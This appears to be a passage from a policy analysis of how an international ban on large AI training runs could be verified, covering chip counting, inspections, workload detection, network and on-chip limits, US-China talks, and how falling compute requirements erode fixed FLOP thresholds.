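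The MIRI agreement lists eleven methods for locating existing chips. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method is for clusters of different sizes, both to a government searching its own territory and to foreigners checking that government's work. This table shows the methods they rate very useful to the foreigners, with the deadline for registering clusters of each size.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline | Methods rated very useful for checking another country |
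|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, power monitoring, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | Compulsory reports, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

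Satellites and power monitoring would not help find sites with fewer than 10,000 chips. Sales records would come from chip companies and from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project would have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Black-market monitoring would cover smugglers, informal dealers and repair shops.

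The other four methods are mainly useful to a government within its own borders. It could pay owners to move their chips into monitored buildings or offer them subsidised electricity there, and it could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch illegal dealers, though governments would not want foreign police doing this on their territory. Investigators could interview the people who build and maintain data centers, including the technicians who install the air conditioning. Firmware tracking would help a little against private owners.

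These ratings are Scher and colleagues' judgement, and nobody has tried the methods together. The weakest ratings are for the methods that matter most against a government that cheats. Such a government would send false reports, and its own police would not investigate it. The remaining methods are sales records, smuggling investigations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident about whistleblowers because they expect governments to adopt such a treaty only when the public is very worried about AI. Their view is plausible for countries where people can contact foreign inspectors safely, but much less so elsewhere.

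The timetable is also tight, because each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. For example, 1,000 chips would need 11.7 days, and their deadline is day 10. A developer who had started before the agreement took effect would finish before the deadline. Governments could reduce this risk by starting early. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended that governments closely track sales and resales of H100s and encourage small owners to keep their chips in large data centers.

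### How close the count could come

An inspectorate would eventually try to match the number of chips made against the number it had found, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear material. Epoch AI's data allow a rough version of this comparison. A June 2026 analysis counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, of which Epoch AI could place 5.2 million, or 26%, at particular sites by the end of March 2026. By early December it had raised its coverage to 46% of the world's capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't examined, so the figure reflects how much a small organisation can find using public information.

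The total is uncertain too. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which discloses a good deal, and least confident in those for Amazon. It estimated Amazon's total partly from the chips at two large campuses, so the counts of chips sold and chips found are not fully independent.

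Estimates of this kind are too imprecise to enforce a limit on training. The 37,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 run are less than 0.2% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025, and the 370 needed for a 10^24 run are about 0.002%. A 1% error in the total would hide about five of the larger clusters or 550 of the smaller ones. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records of each chip and would have to match the serial numbers against the chips they found in each building.

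For new chips, such a register could be nearly exact if inspectors had access to every factory, including those in China. For old chips, the error would be at least as large as the uncertainty about how many were smuggled. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 35 clusters that could each complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Monitoring the factories would stop the number of missing chips from growing, but that number would fall only as inspectors found the chips or the chips wore out.

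## Telling permitted from prohibited use of the chips

Even a complete count of a country's chips can't show whether its developers are obeying a ban on large training runs. Most proposals would let data centers keep running existing models on the same chips, so inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are being used for.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists proving a negative among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement. One log file from a forbidden run shows that somebody broke the rules, but to show that nobody did, a data center's operator has to account for nearly all the work its chips could have done.

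How much chip use can safely go unexplained depends on the limit set for training runs. In a year, 10,000 H100s can do 3.65 million H100-days of work. On the MIRI agreement's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, or 0.3% of that total, so a gap of little more than a day in the records could hide one. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as much work, almost a third of the year's total, and would be hard to miss.

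Four methods could fill in the record:

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Which chips are on site and how the owner has connected them | The site's layout and capacity | Usable now |
| Accounting for chip-hours and re-running samples | What the chips did, and how much of their time is unexplained | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the place that re-runs them | Logs exist, but a trusted place doesn't |
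| Limits on network bandwidth | Little, but they make large training runs slow | Almost nothing | Close, but nobody has published the right limit |
| Meters in the chip | How many operations each chip performed | Little to inspectors, but the meter's maker might hide a backdoor in it | No working prototype |

### Inspectors on site

Ansari considers physical inspection usable today because it needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nobody has changed the connections between the chips. The If Anyone Builds It treaty draft would have inspectors verify chip use continuously at every declared data center, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic.

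A chip looks the same whatever it is computing, so inspectors who only watch the building can learn what the chips could do but not what they are doing. Inspections also take a lot of labour. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI developers. Its strictest level would include short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destroying sample chips to examine them. Its proposers don't consider that level feasible yet.

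Owners would object most to checks at sites that serve both customers and the armed forces. The treaty draft would therefore vary its methods by site, according to how likely the chips there are to run AI and how sensitive the work is to national security. That is probably unavoidable, but it gives a government a reason to claim that its most suspicious site does its most sensitive work.

### Accounting for chip-hours

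Scher and Thiergart describe a more informative check, in which the owner keeps a register of every job and the chip time it used. Inspectors choose some of the jobs, rerun parts of them and check that the results match. They then add up the chip time they haven't confirmed. The data center passes if that total is too small for a prohibited run.

Re-running a training job relies on records that the developer makes during training. In the "proof of learning" method that Ansari reviews, the developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and notes which data it used in between. An inspector can start from one saved copy, repeat the training on the listed data, and check whether this produces the next copy. The developer can also hand over a hash of each copy when saving it. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Ansari lists this method among those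 that still need research, because nobody has yet designed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Inspectors can't repeat a job without its code, data and weights, which are what a company or an army most wants to keep secret. The usual proposal is to repeat the job in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Cryptography might remove the need for such a place. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. The company suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules that slow AI development. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing a proof took 72 to 94 times as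 much work per chip as running the model normally. At that rate, proving even 1% of a data center's replies would increase its computing by 70% to 95%.

Such a proof also does not show what else the chips did that day. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. The first suits a halt on all training, while the second is probably harder but lets some training continue. Even the first requires a way to account for undeclared computation. Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into verifying inference alone.

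Companies could start with simpler records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its chip-hours by type of work, so that outsiders can see how much goes to research on more capable models. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

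For a data center with 10,000 H100s, 6% of a year's work is about 219,000 H100-days. That is enough for eighteen forbidden runs at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but less than a fifth of a run at 10^26. A company with ten times as many chips could fit almost two runs of 10^26 into its 6%. Accounting this accurate might therefore support a high limit on a medium-sized owner. It would not support the MIRI agreement, and Dean and Larsen don't claim it would.

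### Recognising training from its signals

Inspectors might not need to see any code if training had a recognisable pattern. Ansari cites an experiment in which software used power use, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were to identify AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators were cooperating, so they had no reason to disguise their jobs. Even then, the software would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 similar jobs.

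A newer result is more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model only to data from permitted work (inference and idling). The model then flagged at least 99.9% of training periods, including training Kimpson deliberately disguised. It detected disguised training within a median of three seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

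This was a small laboratory test. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is acceptable for one GPU, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce more than 1,000 an hour, and inspectors would need a way to combine the alarms. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupted, the monitor can miss hidden training. Nobody knows how well any of these signals would reveal a run outside the laboratory if a government were determined to conceal it.

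### Limits on the network

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical while leaving the owner free to use the chips for anything else. When many chips train one model together, each calculates adjustments to the weights, and the chips must keep combining their results. For a model with 405 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1-405B, one full set of adjustments takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while a page of chatbot text takes up a few kilobytes.

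Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything outside. The slow connection would easily carry questions to a model and its answers, but not the adjustments that chips exchange during training. Ansari mentions a proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the American export control agency, to keep traffic between groups below one gigabyte per second. At that speed, a single set of adjustments would take more than 13 minutes to send, and a long training run exchanges many thousands of sets.

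Inspectors examine cables and switches but never the owner's code, so the method exposes very little. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising and think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. Ansari agrees that limits outside the chip are fairly close to ready, but rates limits built into the chip as speculative. The review found no quantitative study of how slow the connection must be to stop the largest training runs without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

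A low limit on training creates a further difficulty. On the MIRI agreement's assumptions, 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three months to reach 10^24. Such a group could break a 10^24 limit without sending anything outside the group, so inspectors would have to make the groups much smaller or find out what each one was doing. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the approach at either limit.

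### Meters inside the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chip itself. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Other designs add hardware. One spreads thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops its part of the chip until an authority issues a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

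A different design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a sealed case, where it monitors the data going in and out and counts the operations. If somebody opens the case, the second processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, including the millions already sold. Neither design has a working prototype yet.

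A meter could report a single total and reveal nothing about the code, but a country that buys a metered chip has to trust that the designer hasn't added a way to spy on the country or switch off the chip. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces part of China's suspicion to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Free Times is not a strong source on Chinese policy, but the suspicion is easy to understand. *If you can't trust then verify* assumes that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably never to a chip that both trust. Its "Glass Perimeter" design passes data between the two sides only as pulses of light, so that neither side's electronics touch the other's.

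Ansari thinks meters that can be defeated would still be adequate if they made cheating cost companies more than compliance, and if they showed signs of tampering that inspectors could find when a government attacks its own chips. IAEA inspectors rely on seals in much the same way.

### Ansari's timetable

Ansari's review sorts the mechanisms into four groups, from usable now to speculative. The usable group includes cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls. Ansari rates three of the immature tools that a treaty would most need as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype: chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not hardware tests, and followed the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

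Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip tools, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's review came out, enough chips would have the tools sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

Governments can impose a design on the whole world only while a few companies make the chips, and Ansari warns, without giving a date, that this may not last as long as the development would take. The studies Ansari cites differ widely on China's progress, from "generations behind" in important areas to near parity with recent Western chips. Epoch AI forecasts that China won't replace the most advanced Dutch lithography machines until after 2030, which would leave little time to spare at best. A government that might one day want on-chip verification would therefore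 have to pay for it before deciding whether to ban anything. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend speeding up work on verification now, although they aren't certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

### Warning and delay

The intermediate position is that even if the monitoring tools stay imperfect and can't support a lasting ban, governments might still use them to get warning of advanced AI development and delay it.

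The best argument for requiring developers to declare large runs is that the requirement can still provide warning if inspectors miss a few, whereas a ban aimed at preventing superintelligence may fail if they miss one. An agreement to declare every run above 10^26 FLOP would achieve most of its purpose if inspectors caught nearly all of them, and runs of that size are the easiest to catch. Developers can go ahead with the runs they declare, so they have less reason to cheat. A government that cheats anyway has to use fewer chips or disguise the work, and either is likely to slow it down. Inspections and power meters would be enough to begin with, and the rules could become stricter as the tools improved.

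In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must announce any training run above a threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep building better AI, but neither could take the other by surprise. He calls this weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful.

Others have drawn similar conclusions from the history of arms control. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that rules based on a model's capabilities are most feasible with fairly light verification. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises against designing for the worst case and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

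NIPP, a US defence policy institute, objects that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection applies only partly to a warning agreement, which involves counting but no caps.

Daley himself has more serious doubts, mainly because better assurance exposes more secrets. To check that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival can also learn from the answers how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technology which improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage. AI makes this worse because a government can store harmless-looking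 data and analyse it years later with better systems.

According to Daley, these pressures reinforce one another. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves the other side less certain that its rival is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He adds that no instrument can determine how much checking is adequate. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

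Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the system should pass on only the answer to the compliance question, and the inspected country should be able to check what data left its territory. He says nobody knows whether this would work against a government. He also wants companies, government agencies and independent scientists to start joint tests before negotiators take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

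Timing is one of two conditions that limit how much the intermediate position can achieve. Daley points out that detecting a run only after somebody has finished and copied the model provides information but not a warning. Under the MIRI agreement's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days, so monitoring would have to be continuous and governments would have to agree on their response beforehand.

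The other condition is that both sides want the warning. Daley thinks they would if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. If the leader expects to win outright, a warning helps only its rival. This is a problem for people who worry about superintelligence, because the more decisive a government expects it to be, the less that government gains from giving warning.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

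Researchers from both countries are already working on the technical side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses how to turn general goals into specific claims that each side can check. It describes three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept needs more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

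The official dialogue between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces it to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The two governments held their first talks on AI in September, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

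The main news in November was the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls only days earlier. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain.

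The US Treasury secretary also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. At the start of December, the dialogue had produced promises to talk and an unwritten understanding about military AI, but no announced limit on training for inspectors to check.

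### Switching the chips off

Supporters of a ban answer the claim that the tools aren't ready by pointing to the MIRI agreement's rule that owners must switch off chips if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, inspectors may first restrict how chips operate, for instance by slowing their connections or capping their speed. After an owner turns chips off, inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

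Inspectors can check that a chip is off much more easily than they can find out what a running chip is doing. They can disconnect the power, seal the room and leave a camera, all with today's equipment. The rule would also give governments a strong reason to help develop better verification. In Daley's account, a government can hold back data and leave its rival in doubt, but under this rule the same government would lose the use of its chips.

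Shutting data centers down would be a large loss, because most AI computing probably goes to running models for users. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean such a shutdown, and that verification tools would let data centers turn back on. A shutdown would remove the advantage MIRI sees in monitoring chips instead of dismantling them, which is that the world could keep using today's AI. With the tools of late 2026, governments would probably have to choose between accepting considerable doubt about what the chips were doing and giving up much of that use for several years.

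The rule also requires someone to decide when inspectors are sure enough. The treaty draft gives that decision to the international inspectorate, but a great power would be reluctant to let a foreign body close its data centers because of doubts. The rule would not shut down chips that inspectors have never found.

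## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The number of hidden chips that would matter depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes, and that amount falls every year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP might rule out every dangerous model when governments sign it but allow some three years later, even if everyone complies.

### Three trends

AI gets cheaper for three separate reasons, and each affects a ban differently:

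- Algorithmic efficiency rises, so developers need fewer FLOP for the same capability. Only this trend weakens a limit stated in FLOP.
- Chips do more computing per dollar. A doubling every two to two and a half years, as Heim and colleagues estimated, is a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP stays the same size, but more people can afford it.
- Chips do more computing per watt, by a factor of about 1.6 a year in Scher and Thiergart's estimate. The run still takes the same number of FLOP, but the cluster is easier to hide.

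Gains from better algorithms and more efficient chips multiply. A cluster of H100s that can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days draws about 44 megawatts. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed threefold a year and chips do 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, then two years later a developer could get the same capability in the same time with about 1.9 megawatts. Algorithms would cut the power needed by a factor of nine and chips by a factor of about 2.6.

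In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Prices are a poor guide to any one of these trends, though, because they also depend on the cost of chips and the seller's margin.

### Three estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted scaling laws with an added term for steady improvement over time and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms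 had.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that didn't depend on one or two tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training FLOP, F:

C = k × ln F + b

If F is the amount of compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. The estimate used only three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this rise by k gives the yearly fall in ln F for a given capability, so the compute needed fell by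 a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result is sensitive to k. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold fall each year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who helped draft its agreement. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median across levels was sixteenfold a year, and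 an average using weights Scher chose himself was about sixtyfold.

The rate ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year across individual capability levels. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimated a twentyfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between two and 200. He also checked one pair of models by hand. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of what Alibaba had used for Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model scored higher.

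### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers reach a known capability with less compute after another developer has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, while Scher included them because followers will use whatever models they can get.

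The estimates also cover different years and stages of training. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025, when developers learned to train reasoning models. Those models get better scores partly by using more compute when they answer, so some of the apparent drop in training compute is a shift from training to answering.

Some of the gap is noise, and neither side can be very confident in its estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried something close to Scher's method in an appendix and got about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 400-fold. They considered that result unreliable because there was so little data. Scher replied that their preferred method rests on even less data, just 12 models.

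Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, argued in the comments on Scher's post that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and the same median as before, sixteenfold. Shah then withdrew the claim. He still objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, but he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

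Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year if the amount of data and the size of the model are held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier paper of which he was first author, compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The switch to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains measured (on a logarithmic scale), and later refinements added little. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

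If that is right, part of what looks like steady invention is developers scaling up a few old ideas. Anson Ho, the first author of both Epoch AI estimates, accepted much of this in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he adds that better training data probably explains a large share of the rest. His best guess is still that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and reports a criticism that his 2024 method could have overstated the rate by up to nine times.

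*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that the 2024 estimate, a guess by Dario Amodei and a study of AI prices all come out at three- or fourfold a year. It questions whether the three numbers describe the same thing, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

If governments want a ban to keep a known capability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of more hands, the catch-up rate is the one that matters. The frontier rate matters for preventing superintelligence, which nobody has built, and governments can hope that this rate would slow under a ban. All these figures come from a period when companies were spending more each year and each new model could help to train the next. Under a ban, nobody could legally build bigger models to learn from.

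### How fast a fixed limit wears out

If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run that takes F today will take F ÷ g^t after t years. A tenfold drop therefore takes ln 10 ÷ ln g years. The table applies this to the MIRI agreement's limits. It ignores improvements in chips and assumes that each rate continues.

| Fall per year | Whose estimate | Years for a tenfold drop | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does now | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
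|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 4.9 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The fourth column matters because the agreement lets anyone carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, such a run could produce a capability that requires a banned run today after about four years. At sixteenfold a year, it could do so after 20 months. The last column applies these rates to the rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. To keep limiting capability to the same level, governments would have to lower that number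 after one year to about five at threefold, or to one at sixteenfold.

The limit already allows more capable models than it did when MIRI chose it. MIRI set it at 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind, about a year and a half ago. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of that size today can match a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP then, which is what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. If it falls tenfold a year, the equivalent is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

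DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the ban line. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would roughly match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, with an 80% range that ended at 10^24. Although they disagreed about the method, both expected that by autumn 2026 a developer could legally train, under monitoring, a model about as capable as one the agreement would have banned in 2025.

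Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate when they drafted the agreement in November 2025. A month later, Scher was using a twentyfold rate for catch-up. The draft's thresholds are only proposals, and he could defend them as a first step, but at his newer rate they would have to fall tenfold about every nine months to keep known capabilities out of reach.

None of these rates can last for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need. If the compute needed fell threefold every year for twenty years, 10^24 FLOP would shrink to about 3 × 10^14, which one H100 can do in under a second. The decline must slow long before then, but nobody knows when.

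### Who gains from better algorithms

Falling compute requirements help the biggest developers as well as the small ones. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown named two effects. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including those who already had the most compute, can train a better model than before.

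If efficiency improves tenfold, a university that can afford 10^23 FLOP can build a model that used to take 10^24. A company with 10^26 can build one that would have taken 10^27, so the gap between them remains. Pilz and his co-authors concluded that large spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, and that the rest of the world can use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare.

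Regulators have good reason to watch the largest training runs, because the developer with the most chips still leads, even though any fixed FLOP threshold soon becomes outdated. Watching them helps a government that wants warning of dangerous capabilities more than one that wants to prevent them. Prevention depends on keeping every developer below an absolute level of capability, and as training becomes more efficient, developers who train just below the compute limit get closer to that level. Under the MIRI agreement, though, those developers would be training under inspection, so officials might see a worrying ability appear in a legal run before anyone reproduced it in secret.

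### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Even a threshold that governments updated regularly would fail if training FLOP stopped predicting what a model can do. The usual example is GPT-5, which OpenAI reportedly trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That difference is about one year's progress for the leading models as a group. Ho also points out that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, a month after Grok 4 came out.

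Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that newer small models often beat older large ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She thought fixed thresholds were likely to fail, and that if governments used thresholds at all, they should adjust them over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

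The 2025 and 2026 evidence mostly supports her view of fixed thresholds. In February 2026 Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than new algorithms. But across the models in the 2025 paper, capability still rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By the paper's figures, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, and a year of better algorithms and data adds about 0.3 with compute held fixed, so a developer with a tenth of the compute is about 16 months behind. FLOP is a fair guide to capability among models of the same date, but comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one requires a correction that nobody can calculate precisely.

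Reinforcement learning and inference complicate the count further. Every model that set a new record on the same scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning methods raised scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The MIRI agreement counts reinforcement learning because it defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights. Analysts usually leave out the compute that a larger model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, and regulators would still have to decide whether to count it.

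The compute a model uses to answer is called inference and is separate from training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that the effect of increased inference on governance depends on how developers use it. If they use it to serve customers, a model's ability depends on how much compute its owner uses for each answer, and limits on training compute lose much of their purpose. If they use it inside the laboratory to produce better training data, the consequences are harder to predict and could include a cycle in which each model helps improve the next.

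Ord's argument weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for chip controls, because someone who needs a great deal of inference to do something dangerous still needs chips, which inspectors can count. Scher thinks inference is cheap enough to ignore when judging catastrophic risk, and cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thinks the tasks that matter are those at the edge of what models can do, and that inference for them costs enough to count. If Shah is right, the number of chips somebody owns remains a useful limit on the harm they can do, even with a model trained under the threshold.

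### Lowering the limits

To address falling compute requirements, supporters of a ban propose that governments lower the compute thresholds as algorithms improve and restrict research into better algorithms. The MIRI agreement includes both measures.

Under the agreement, the head of the Technical Body could lower the training limits or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. This is much quicker than Miotti's yearly review. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the limit would be ten times too high by the time of each review. But every reduction would affect more owners, and either country could use its veto to protect its own companies.

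Compute limits can also be lowered only so far. Scher and colleagues write that if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and say it would be wrong to try. Scher and Thiergart had earlier warned that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers, and that agreements might have to shift focus to inference or post-training.

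### Restricting research

For that reason the agreement restricts research as well. Article VIII covers four kinds:

- Training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs.
- Methods for training outside monitored facilities or for getting round the FLOP limits.
- Advances in making AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

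The last two target price-performance and energy efficiency, so the agreement is meant to stop all three trends that gradually weaken a ban. A new division of the Technical Body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

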